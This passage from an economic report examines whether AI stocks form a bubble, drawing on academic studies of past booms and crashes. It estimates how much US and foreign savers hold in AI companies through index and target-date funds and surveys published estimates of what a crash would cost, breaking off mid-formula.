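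The change shows up in a single term of the equation for the logarithm of the new sector's market value relative to its capital:

if the economy never adopts the technology: + ½ A²σ²

if the economy has just adopted it: + ½ (1 − 2γ) A²σ²

Here σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, A increases with the time over which the gain would build up, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the coefficient of A²σ² goes from +0.5 to −3.5. With their other baseline values, a technology that barely qualifies for adoption ends up with a share price about 80% lower than one that barely misses, although their expected profits are almost the same.

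In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors never expect prices to fall. They simulated the model economy 50,000 times, and it adopted the new technology in roughly 2% of the runs. In those runs, new-technology shares on average rose and then fell. Across all the runs, investors earned the returns they had expected. The bubble is visible only in hindsight, among the technologies that succeeded.

### Investors who expect past gains to continue

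In the main rival account, investors extrapolate, expecting recent gains to continue. Good news raises a share price, the rise attracts buyers who expect more of the same, and their buying raises the price again. Eventually the price is far above what profits could justify. It can then fall without any bad news, because buying slows. Surveys of investors' expectations give this account some support.

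The accounts differ about what should happen while prices are falling. According to Pástor and Veronesi, the new technology's profits should still be improving, and its shares should be moving more closely with the rest of the market. Economists measure this movement with beta, the percentage by which a share typically moves when the market moves 1%. The Nasdaq's beta against other American shares doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, although the early estimates are very imprecise. Pástor and Veronesi doubt that extrapolation alone would produce this pattern, but they accept that it could contribute. If panic was involved, it might be a simpler explanation, since frightened investors who sell everything at once also make shares move together.

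Profits provide a better test. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) applies it to the dot-com crash, comparing share prices with profits per dollar of shareholders' capital for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. Profitability fell along with prices, so the crash came with bad news about the companies. This counts against the model of Pástor and Veronesi, but it doesn't prove that investors had been extrapolating, because rational investors would also have sold when they learned that profits would be lower than they had hoped.

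Gutierrez and Ready also think the model's bubble depends on an artificial assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the price drops at once. If companies can adopt the technology whenever it becomes worthwhile, each piece of good news only brings the expected date a bit closer. The extra risk then enters the price gradually, and rising profits outweigh it.

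Pástor and Veronesi had also examined flexible timing and reported a similar rise and fall, but in the ratio of price to capital. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that the price itself kept rising and the ratio fell only because capital grew faster. None of the sixteen combinations of settings they plotted produced a bubble, though more extreme settings still could.

They then examined the shares held by five AI funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together. According to a survey they cite, about 70% of firms were already using AI, so a strong risk effect should have been lowering prices by then. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the risk created by wide adoption is unlikely to be the reason. They compared the data visually, without a formal statistical test, and the data end nine months before the October 2026 record.

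The fall that followed looks a little more like the model, because prices dropped while profits were growing quickly. But investors said they worried that AI would not be profitable, which is different from worrying that the whole economy would depend on it. And on 20 November, when chip shares plunged, most shares outside technology rose.

A more formal kind of test looks for explosive growth in the price itself:

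price today = a + b × price yesterday + a random change

One test for bubbles models each price as b times the previous price, plus a random change. If b equals 1, past prices are little help in predicting the next change, but if b is above 1, rises feed on themselves and growth is explosive. The economists Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu found explosive growth in Nasdaq prices from about the middle of 1995, nearly five years before the peak, but none in dividends. The test would be harder to interpret for AI shares because AI companies' profits have been accelerating as well.

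### Industries whose prices doubled

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examined 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014 for cases where an industry's shares gained at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. An industry that rose 150% while the market rose 50% would qualify. In 21 of the 40 episodes found, the industry then crashed, defined as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. By comparison, the chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period was 14%.

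| Two-year rise, both in total and beyond the market | Episodes | Crashed within two years | Average return over the next two years, compared with cash | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | +21% | +4% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | +11% | +3% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 0% | +1% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | −10% | 0% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | −30% | −14% |
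| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | −28% | −10% |

Larger booms are much more likely to end in a crash, but no more likely to be followed by another large gain. Among industries whose stocks had risen at least 100%, only 18% went on to beat cash by 40% or more over two years. Among those that had risen at least 150%, 13% did.

Computer software appears in the list three times. Its shares met the test in 1978 and gained another 128% in two years. They met it again in 1992 and gained 42%. After they met it in 1999, they rose for eleven months and then lost 60%.

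These percentages are less precise than they look. The 21 crashes fall into about eight groups by date, with four industries around 1929 and five around 2000, so there are far fewer than 40 independent cases. The percentages also depend on how a boom is defined. When Greenwood and colleagues considered only an industry's lead over the market, the estimated chance of a crash after a lead of 100 points was about 35%. A separate sample from outside the United States gave a similar result to the main one, with 53 crashes after 107 booms, but many of those booms were also connected because internet shares rose in many countries at once.

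Crashes were more likely when prices had risen more abruptly and become more volatile, and when newer companies had done better than older ones. In the industries that crashed, 34% of companies had recently issued a substantial number of new shares, compared with 22% in the others. Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the two groups. Sales grew fast in both, so fast-growing sales at AI companies are not much reassurance.

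### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. One of his examples is the economist Robert Shiller's warning in December 1996 that American shares were too expensive. An index of the whole market then stood at 1,518, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017). It more than doubled by September 2000, then fell to a low of 1,739 in March 2003, which was still 15% higher than when Shiller gave his warning.

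Greenwood and colleagues agree with Fama about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% in the year after they met the test and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. The two-year average is near zero because losses of 42% in the industries that crashed almost exactly cancel out gains of 46% in the others.

Timing is the other difficulty. The industries that crashed kept rising for about six months before crashing, and gained another 30% on average. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999, rose another 113% over seventeen months and then fell 68%. A trader who bet against them in March 1999 could have gone bankrupt before the crash.

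The comparison with cash is less favourable to Fama. Industries that had doubled did 10% worse than cash over the next two years, while the average industry did 21% better. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 11 points on the first figure, which is too large to show that the true return was below cash, but the gap from the usual 21% is hard to attribute to chance. These industries still matched the market because the whole market tended to do badly after their booms.

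Greenwood and colleagues also tested whether eleven warning signs could predict returns, and corrected for the chance that one or two would appear to work by luck. Four signs still predicted American returns compared with cash, but none predicted returns compared with the market. Seven did so in the international sample. Even the successful strategies earned nothing extra over one year, and they rely on signs that the researchers already knew had worked.

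Greenwood and colleagues believe this meets Fama's standard, but it seems to answer only half of his objection. An investor can see that the risk of a crash is high, and might have gained by moving to cash for two years or more, but there is only weak evidence that switching to other American shares would have made money. Knowing about the higher risk could still be useful to someone about to retire, even if the average return is normal.

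### National markets that doubled

Whole stock markets crash less often than single industries. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, collected yearly returns for 41 countries from 1900 to 2014, including markets that closed after wars and revolutions. He found 72 cases in which a market at least doubled in one calendar year. In the following year, the market lost at least half its value in three of these cases and doubled again in six. Five years after the boom, the market was worth less than half its end-of-boom level in 11 cases and had at least doubled again in 19.

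Because the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s took longer than a year, Goetzmann also looked at markets that had doubled in three years. Five years later, 10% of them had halved and 22% had doubled again. For all markets, whether or not they had boomed, the figures were 6% and 26%. Halving was therefore more likely after a boom, but still unusual.

Goetzmann's 10% is lower than the 53% for industries partly because he defined a crash differently. He required a fall of 50% and compared prices at fixed dates, so a market that crashed in the second year and had partly recovered by the fifth might not count. A national market also contains many industries, and some usually hold up when others collapse.

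Goetzmann's figures are the better guide for a saver with an S&P 500 fund, and the industry figures are better for someone with an AI fund. The S&P 500 had risen about 81% in the three years to its record on 6 October 2026, so even with the whole AI boom, the American market fell just short of his definition of a boom.

### A worked example with chip shares

The PHLX Semiconductor index tracks thirty large US-listed chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It is one of the oldest indexes that now depend heavily on AI. The table compares its rise over several two-year periods with that of the S&P 500, excluding dividends, and applies the industry crash rates.

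| Two-year period | Chip index | S&P 500 | Lead | Matching crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 to end of 2023 | +6% | 0% | 6 points | 14% (any industry) |
| Mid-October 2022 to mid-October 2024 | about +145% | +64% | about 80 points | 36% |
| End of 2022 to end of 2024 | +97% | +53% | 44 points | Between 14% and 20% |
| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | +70% | +44% | 26 points | Between 14% and 20% |

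Moving the start of the period eleven weeks later, from October to December 2022, roughly halves the estimated risk. Chip shares had hit a low in October 2022, so a period that begins there includes the whole rebound. More than half of the 97% rise in the table came from a strong market, so applying the 53% crash rate for industries that had doubled would exaggerate the risk.

Chip shares fell by about a third between October 2024 and April 2025, then climbed to new records. The fall was too small to count as a crash by the 40% standard.

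When the S&P 500 set its record on 6 October 2026, it was about 36% higher than two years earlier. An AI index would have needed to rise about 136% to lead the market by 100 points and reach the row with a 53% crash rate. The Nasdaq Composite had risen 52%, a lead of about 16 points, well short of the 50 needed for the 20% row. Nvidia's market value had roughly doubled, so it also fell short of a 100-point lead, though a narrow index of faster-rising AI shares might have reached it.

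### Booms financed with debt

The harm a crash does depends heavily on who borrowed during the boom. *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) covers share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870. It counts a bubble when prices, after inflation, rose well above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. Because the definition includes a fall, the sample can show what happens after crashes but not how often booms end in them.

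Researchers have found that bubbles accompanied by rapid growth in lending were more likely to lead to financial crises, and that deeper recessions and slower recoveries tended to follow. When an investor without debts loses money on shares, the loss mostly affects only that investor. An investor who has borrowed may have to sell, as margin buyers did in 1929, or cut spending to repay the loan. If borrowers default, banks lose money and lend less to everyone else.

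Housing bubbles did the most damage, probably because so many households buy homes with borrowed money. Macrosynergy's *The toxic combination of leverage and bubbles* quotes research that found that, when credit was growing faster than average, housing bubbles did more than twice as much harm to the economy as share bubbles. The dot-com crash and the American housing crash of 2008 fit this pattern.

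Debt matters even without a bubble. *When Credit Bites Back* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2011), an earlier study of nearly 200 recessions, found that the more lending had grown during an expansion, the worse the next recession tended to be.

These results suggest that a fall in AI shares would do less damage if most of the losses hit people who had bought with their own savings than if they hit lenders who had financed data centres. But the 2015 study measures credit by bank loans and leaves out much of the lending outside banks. If bond investors and private funds supplied most of the money for data centres, bank lending could look normal while risk built up elsewhere.

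## Who owns AI stocks through retirement accounts and index funds

How much a lasting fall in AI shares would hurt savers depends on who they are and how much of their money is in AI. A Gallup survey in April 2026 found that 58% of US adults own shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to The Motley Fool. A Federal Reserve survey from 2025 found that 61% have a retirement account but only 37% hold shares, bonds or funds outside one, so for many people the retirement account is their only link to the stock market.

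### How much of Americans' money is in shares

Reporters and bloggers give figures for this ranging from 21% to 48.2%. All the figures with a clear origin come from the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts, which estimate each quarter what each part of the economy owns and owes. They differ because some writers count more kinds of shareholding than others, and because some divide by financial assets and others by total wealth.

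The highest figure, 48.2%, is for the end of June 2026. Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* (2026), a promotional article that quotes the Fed's data, reports $74.0 trillion of shares out of $153.5 trillion of financial assets. The $74.0 trillion includes shares that people own directly or through mutual funds, pension plans and other arrangements. It also includes the holdings of nonprofit organisations such as universities and foundations, which the Fed counts together with households. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, "corporate equities" covers privately held corporations as well as listed ones, so some of the total is not in the stock market.

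Financial assets do not include houses, which are the main asset of many families. When housing and other physical assets are included, shares make up 34.0% of the total. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) used this measure and reported a record 33% at the end of 2025. Axios called the total "wealth", but the figure matches a Federal Reserve series for shares as a percentage of total assets, before subtracting debts.

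Economist Menzie Chinn's blog post *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026) uses a narrower count of shares. It puts shares and mutual funds at 31% of household net worth (assets minus debts), up from 26% in 2000. Net worth was $183 trillion at the end of March, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026), and grew by $12.8 trillion in the next three months, so 31% of it is about $61 trillion. The count leaves out shares inside pension plans, including 401(k)s, which probably explains most of the gap between $61 trillion and $74 trillion, but it includes mutual funds that hold bonds. Chinn had to estimate the latest values from movements in the S&P 500 because the Fed had not yet published them in the form he needed.

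*Americans now have a record 40% of financial assets in stocks* (Mark, 2026) gives a less precise figure, "more than 40%", for American shares alone and calls it the highest level since the 1950s. The 48.2% figure includes foreign shares, so both numbers could be right. But the comparison with the 1950s is misleading if it suggests that households held as much in shares then. In the Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities* (2026), the data series behind the 48.2%, shares never exceeded about 25% of financial assets in that decade. They have been above 40% since the end of 2023.

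The 21% figure is the hardest to trace. At the end of June it would have equaled about $41 trillion, far below either of the Fed's totals. It might include only directly owned shares, not mutual funds or pension plans, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

| Latest figure | Shares counted | Divided by | Same measure in early 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2% | Direct holdings, funds and pension plans; includes nonprofits | Financial assets | 38.7% |
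| 34.0% | The same | All assets, including housing | About 27% |
| 31% | Direct holdings and mutual funds | Net worth | 26% |
| 21% | Probably direct holdings only | Net worth | Unclear |

The first three measures are all between a fifth and a quarter higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom. This comparison is more useful than any single percentage because it depends little on the definition used.

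A record share doesn't mean that people have been rushing to buy. Rising prices increase the percentage even if nobody buys anything. If shares start at a fraction *s* of financial assets, and their prices change by *x* while everything else stays the same, the new fraction is

new fraction = s(1 + x) ÷ (1 + sx)

The Federal Reserve currently estimates that shares were 44.7% of financial assets at the end of March 2026. A 15% rise in share prices would be enough to explain the increase to 48.2% that it recorded over the next three months. An 11.6% fall, the size of the S&P 500's drawdown by 20 November, would cut the figure from 48.2% to about 45%. The Fed revises these estimates, and in June it put the end-of-March figure at 45.8%, 1.1 percentage points higher than it does now.

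### Rich households and older households

A small number of households own most of the stock, so the national total is a poor guide to what a typical family owns. The Federal Reserve estimates each group's holdings by taking the group's percentage of every asset from a detailed survey of families, which it runs every three years, and applying that percentage to the totals in the Financial Accounts. According to the Fed's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, figures for the quarters between surveys are interpolated, and figures for the quarters after the latest survey are forecasts.

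By this method, the richest 1% of households owned 50.9% of shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorest half owned 0.6%. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the richest tenth owned 88%. The middle rows of this table were calculated by subtraction.

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds outside pension plans | Share of all wealth |
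|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | About 37% | – |
| Next 40% | About 11% | – |
| Poorest half | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The figures for all wealth come from Beren (2026), *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. Share ownership is much more unequal than wealth overall, which is itself very unequal.

The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the holdings of the poorer half of households at $374 billion. Spread over roughly 67 million households, that is about $5,600 each. Most of them have less, because a few with large holdings raise the average. The estimate is also shaky. In June, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put the poorer half's share at 1.1% for the first quarter, but the dollar figures released in September imply about half that. A revision that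 large would matter for studying trends among poorer families, but they own very little of the market under either estimate.

The often-quoted figure for the richest tenth's share of "the stock market" leaves out workplace retirement plans, whose ownership is less concentrated. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth (the richest 1% excluding the top 0.1%) held 10.6% of the money in workplace accounts and similar plans in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026). A year earlier, the same group held 26% of other shares and mutual funds, according to *Share of Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares*, a copy of Fed data on another website. Annual limits on workers' 401(k) contributions probably explain part of the difference.

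If AI stocks fell, rich households would bear most of the dollar losses, but many middle-class households would lose smaller amounts through their retirement accounts. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports from the Fed's newest survey that fewer than one family in five owns individual shares. The typical holding among families that own them rose 83% in three years, to $30,000.

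Older families have the most to lose. The Fed's survey results, published in October 2026 as *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, showed moderate gains for most families but a growing group under financial stress. Median net worth rose 37% among families headed by someone aged 75 or over and fell 23% among the youngest families, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). The overall median rose 2%. The oldest group has about 18 million households, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*, and is now the wealthiest age group in the country.

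ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) attributes this group's wealth to steady gains in the stock market. EconoTimes also cites the value of family businesses and retirement accounts. Net worth includes homes too, so the 37% does not measure exposure to shares, let alone AI stocks. But it suggests that many of the gains from the boom went to people who are already spending their savings and have few or no working years left to replace them.

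### What $100,000 in a fund contains

Look-through exposure is the share of a saver's money that ends up in particular companies once every fund has been opened up to its holdings. The calculation multiplies two percentages for each fund and adds up the results:

exposure = (share of savings in fund 1 × companies' weight in fund 1) + (share of savings in fund 2 × companies' weight in fund 2) + …

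A saver with everything in an S&P 500 fund has $29,000 in five companies, as mentioned earlier, or $39,000 if we count the ten largest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this concentration is close to its highest level in 35 years.

Target-date funds move savers' money from shares into bonds as they near retirement. Vanguard's Target Retirement funds are among the most widely held. In their prospectus, the planned mix for a 30-year-old who expects to retire around 2060 is about 90% shares and 10% bonds. At 65 it is about half and half. Vanguard puts 60% of the shares portion into American companies and 40% into foreign ones, so American shares make up about 54% of the younger saver's money and 30% of the older one's.

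The American portion is in a fund that covers the whole market, including thousands of companies too small for the S&P 500. The S&P 500 companies are roughly 85% of that market by value. Five companies that make up 29% of the S&P 500 are therefore about 25% of the whole-market fund (0.29 × 0.85). For the 30-year-old, the exposure is

$100,000 × 0.54 × 0.29 × 0.85 ≈ $13,300

and for the 65-year-old it is

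$100,000 × 0.30 × 0.29 × 0.85 ≈ $7,400

There is no agreed list of AI stocks, and they are not the same as the five largest companies. People often use the Magnificent Seven, which Marketplace's *Your retirement account is probably invested in AI* (2026) puts at a third of the S&P 500. That group includes Tesla, which mostly sells cars, and leaves out chipmakers such as Broadcom and AMD. In late 2025, JPMorgan found that thirty companies linked to AI made up about 44% of the index. The narrowest count would include only Nvidia, whose sales depend more directly on AI than those of any other giant company. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion after its rebound on 23 November, or roughly 6% of the index.

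| Companies counted as AI stocks | Weight in S&P 500 | $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund | 30-year-old's target-date fund | 65-year-old's target-date fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | About 6% | $6,000 | $2,800 | $1,500 |
| Five largest companies | 29% | $29,000 | $13,300 | $7,400 |
| Magnificent Seven | About 33% | $33,000 | $15,100 | $8,400 |
| Ten largest companies | 39% | $39,000 | $17,900 | $9,900 |
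| JPMorgan's thirty (2025) | About 44% | $44,000 | $20,200 | $11,200 |

The estimated share of savings in AI depends on which companies count as AI companies. That choice changes the estimate about sevenfold, more than the choice of fund does. Anyone who gives a percentage for American retirement savings "in AI" has made this choice, even if they don't say so.

The target-date figures are a little too low because they leave out AI stocks in the foreign portion. That portion holds Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, along with the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. If such companies made up a tenth of the foreign shares, they would add $3,600 to the younger saver's exposure and $2,000 to the older one's. Other fund companies use different mixes. T. Rowe Price, for example, plans to have about 55%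 in shares at retirement, and its managers pick many of the shares themselves.

Older savers usually have larger accounts, so comparing exposure per $100,000 understates how many dollars they have at risk relative to younger savers. If the 30-year-old has saved $40,000 and the 65-year-old $300,000, the younger saver has about $5,300 in the five largest companies and the older saver about $22,200. That is a smaller share of the older saver's account but about four times as much money, and the older saver will need it sooner.

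The table omits two kinds of indirect exposure. Amazon and Alphabet are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so many savers had a stake in these AI developers before the public could buy shares in them. A target-date fund's bonds may also include some that technology companies sold to pay for data centres. Those bonds would probably hold their value much better than the companies' shares, as long as the companies could repay the debt.

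### Savers who hold a single fund

Roughly two-thirds of savers with a 401(k) at Fidelity, one of the largest providers, keep everything in a target-date fund, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. For them, the figures in the last two columns cover nearly all of their workplace savings, though many have other accounts or a spouse with a different plan. Fidelity's customers may not be typical, but Pawan Jain, a finance professor at Texas A&M University, writes in the Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *How to protect your retirement savings if the AI boom fizzles* that most 401(k) savers hold such a fund.

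Many people who own AI stocks through a retirement account never chose the fund that holds them, an arrangement Jain describes as saving on autopilot. A 2006 law encouraged American employers to enrol workers in retirement plans automatically, and the Department of Labor then approved target-date funds as a default investment for workers who didn't choose one.

When shares rise faster than bonds in a boom, the manager of a target-date fund sells some shares to return to the planned mix. This steadies only the split between shares and bonds. Within the American portion, AI stocks still gain weight as their prices rise, so rebalancing removes only part of the increase in the saver's exposure to them. A 401(k) saver who picked an S&P 500 fund years ago and never changed it doesn't have even this partial protection.

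The same arithmetic reduces concentration when the largest companies' shares fall. If the five largest companies lost 20% and nothing else moved, their weight in the S&P 500 would go from 29% to 24.6% without any saver selling a share. Percentages from before Nvidia's steep fall may overstate how much a saver has in the company now.

### The case for a concentrated index

Savers with index funds have gained from the market's concentration. The S&P 500 rose just over 50% in the five years to November 2026. The number of Fidelity customers with at least $1 million in a 401(k) reached a record 769,000 in June. That number fell about 2% by the third quarter, before the worst of the sell-off, but was still 15% higher than a year earlier.

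A few companies can produce much of an index's gain. In a hypothetical index that rises from 100 to 150, five companies grow from 20% of the total to 29%. Their combined value rises from 20 to 43.5 (29% of 150), a gain of about 118%, while the other companies rise from 80 to 106.5, a gain of 33%. A saver who avoided the five because they looked too big would earn 33% instead of 50%. Nobody knows in advance which companies will win, so owning the whole index is a sensible way to make sure of holding some winners.

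Only part of the $29,000 is a bet on AI. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, Apple from phones, and Amazon from online shopping and rented computing that companies bought long before ChatGPT. These businesses would still exist if AI disappointed everyone. If hopes for AI accounted for a fifth of such a company's share price, losing those hopes would cut the price by 20%, assuming its other businesses carried on as before. That would be a painful loss, but a much smaller one than that of a dot-com company with no other income.

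AI is most of Nvidia's business. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are more diversified, but they are also spending money on Nvidia's products that they couldn't recover if AI proved unprofitable. A sell-off can also lower the share prices of good businesses along with bad ones, at least for a while.

The November fall lends some support to both sides. The S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $65 trillion at the October record, and Nvidia lost about $3 trillion of its value by 20 November. That loss accounts for about four percentage points of the index's 11.6% fall, or more than a third of it. The other companies together lost a much smaller share of their value than Nvidia did, which is what diversification is supposed to achieve.

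Martin Mulyadi, an accounting professor at Shenandoah University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an index fund spreads money over 500 companies without spreading the risk evenly. That seems fair, though index funds may still be a good choice for most people. The uneven risk is mainly a problem for savers who think that owning 500 companies means they have little money in any one of them.

### How new AI companies enter index funds

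Savers who don't want to own a newly listed company may still end up owning it through an index fund, because the fund's manager buys whatever the index provider adds. Providers have different rules about how soon they can add a new company, as Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 illustrates.

| Index | When a large new company can enter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US indexes (formerly CRSP) | Within five trading days | Late November at the earliest |
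| Russell 1000 | Weeks after listing | Expected on 11 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | After about 15 trading days, under a fast-entry rule | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | After at least 12 months | November 2027 at the earliest |

The first row comes from Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), and the Russell date comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Vanguard's whole-market fund follows one of the Morningstar indexes, so a young worker in a Vanguard target-date fund could own a small stake in Anthropic about a year before someone who holds only an S&P 500 fund.

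The S&P 500 has the strictest rules. Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, warns that Anthropic might never get in, even after the waiting period. S&P has long required a record of profits, and a committee makes the final decision. These rules protect savers from buying during the first excited months of trading, but they can also make savers buy successful companies late. Tesla joined in December 2020, ten years after it listed, when its price had risen about sevenfold that year.

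An index provider must also decide how much weight to give a newcomer. Most count only the public float, meaning the shares that outside investors can actually buy, and ignore those that founders, employees and early backers still hold. Before the listing, reports valued Anthropic at $1.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and Vanguard expected a float of only 5% to 7%. Taking the middle of both ranges,

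float value ≈ $1.25 trillion × 0.06 = $75 billion

The Anthropic shares available to trade at first would make up about 0.1% of the American stock market, so $100,000 in a whole-market fund would include about $100 of Anthropic stock. If all the shares eventually became available and the price stayed the same, that amount would rise to about $1,700. Index funds would therefore do most of their buying later, as early shareholders sold.

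The Nasdaq-100 gives Anthropic more weight. It covers 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and funds and other products holding more than $800 billion track it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). If they buy $6 billion of Anthropic, the company will make up about 0.75% of a typical fund, or $750 of every $100,000. It would make up about a third of that if the index counted only its publicly tradable shares. Invesco QQQ alone would buy about $4.5 billion of the $6 billion.

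Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion, twice as much. He compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because the funds have to buy at any price. He argues that companies used to wait a year or more to join an index, which gave investors time to study their results. SpaceX joined through the faster process in the summer, and he expects OpenAI to be next.

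Vanguard replies that quick entry keeps an index representative of the market, that the rules are not new, and that low weights limit the effect on savers. The effect is indeed small, at least for now. A saver with $100,000 in a whole-market fund would lose about $100 if Anthropic's shares became worthless.

Parekh's argument about the price is stronger. Index funds would absorb 8% of the $75 billion float if they bought $6 billion of shares and 16% if they bought $12 billion, and they can't choose to wait. Other traders know the date in advance, so they can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. Index savers would then pay somewhat more, and early shareholders would find it easier to sell. The cost to each saver is small in this case, but it would grow if several companies of this size listed in quick succession and the providers added all of them within weeks.

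### Savers and governments in other countries

People outside the United States own AI stocks through the same kind of funds. American companies make up a little over 60% of a typical index of the world's shares, and the five largest make up about a sixth of it. A saver in London or Sydney who puts 100,000 pounds or dollars into a global share fund has roughly 17,000 in those five companies. That is more than the 30-year-old American above has in them through the target-date fund, because the global fund holds no bonds.

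Norway has the largest single public holding. Its government saves its oil and gas income in the Government Pension Fund Global, which was worth 19.7 trillion kroner (about $1.7 trillion) at the end of 2024, with 71% in shares. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Its managers may depart only slightly from an index that the finance ministry has approved, so the country invests much like someone saving through an index fund. In 2025 the fund held about 1.3% of Nvidia. If it still held that much at the October 2026 record, the stake was worth almost $80 billion, or about $14,000 for every person in Norway.

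Norwegians don't have individual accounts in their country's sovereign wealth fund, so they wouldn't see a personal balance drop if its AI stocks fell. The government uses the fund to pay for a fifth or more of its budget, and a rule limits withdrawals to an average of about 3% of the fund's value a year. A lasting fall would therefore affect people slowly, through lower public spending or higher taxes, and they might not connect those changes with AI stocks.

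In Britain, exposure depends heavily on a worker's age and type of pension. Older private-sector schemes promise a fixed income, and the employer has to make up any shortfall. These schemes had about 61% of their money in shares in 2006 but now have less than 20%, having moved mostly into bonds. A fall in AI stocks would do their members little direct harm. Younger workers mostly have individual accounts, which employers have had to offer automatically since 2012. The standard fund in these accounts usually invests heavily in global shares while the worker is young, and the worker bears the loss if those shares fall.

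Australians have even less choice about saving. Employers must pay 12% of wages into a retirement fund, and these funds held more than A$4 trillion in 2025. About 30% of the money in the larger funds was in foreign listed shares, according to the country's financial regulator. The five largest American companies make up close to a fifth of a developed-country share index. If the funds' foreign shares followed such an index, each A$100,000 of retirement savings had between A$5,000 and A$6,000 in those five companies. This is less than half the young American's exposure, because Australian funds also hold a lot of shares in domestic banks and mining companies, as well as property and infrastructure.

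## Calculations of what a crash would cost

Economists estimate that an AI crash would cost American shareholders from about $10 trillion to about $40 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because the economists start from different totals and assume different falls in stock prices. They all assume that a crash happens, so their estimates don't measure how likely one is.

### Five estimates of the loss

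The best-known estimate comes from Gita Gopinath, a former senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in an October 2025 article for The Economist that the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) reprinted. She calculated that a fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or roughly 70% of a year's national output. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, compared with the roughly $4 trillion in today's money that they lost after 2000.

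Gopinath did not explain her method, and her figure of $15 trillion for foreign losses is hard to reproduce. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* put foreigners' holdings of American shares at $18 trillion in late 2025. If those shares fell 49%, as the S&P 500 did after 2000, foreigners would lose about $9 trillion. A $15 trillion loss would require the shares to fall by more than 80%, or large losses on other assets too.

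By The Economist's own, milder calculation, a fall comparable to the dot-com bust would reduce American households' net worth by 8%, or about $14 trillion. The magazine counts shares as only 21% of household wealth, so the 8% implies that share prices would fall by about 38%.

In *What If?*, on Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn also used the dot-com crash as his model. He applied the 26% drop in market value between the last quarter of 2000 and the last quarter of 2001 to the $51 trillion that households held in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, which gives a loss of $13.3 trillion. The whole fall from peak to low was 49%, which would give a loss of $25 trillion on the same holdings.

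The other two estimates start from the price-to-earnings ratio. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group in Washington, supposes that the market's ratio drops from 40 to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019. Households owned about $40 trillion of shares by his count, so they would lose $10 trillion. Baker assumes the ratio returns to its historical average, which he thinks would halve the value of an $80 trillion market.

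Both calculations hold profits constant. In general,

change in price = (new ratio ÷ old ratio) × (1 + growth in profits) − 1

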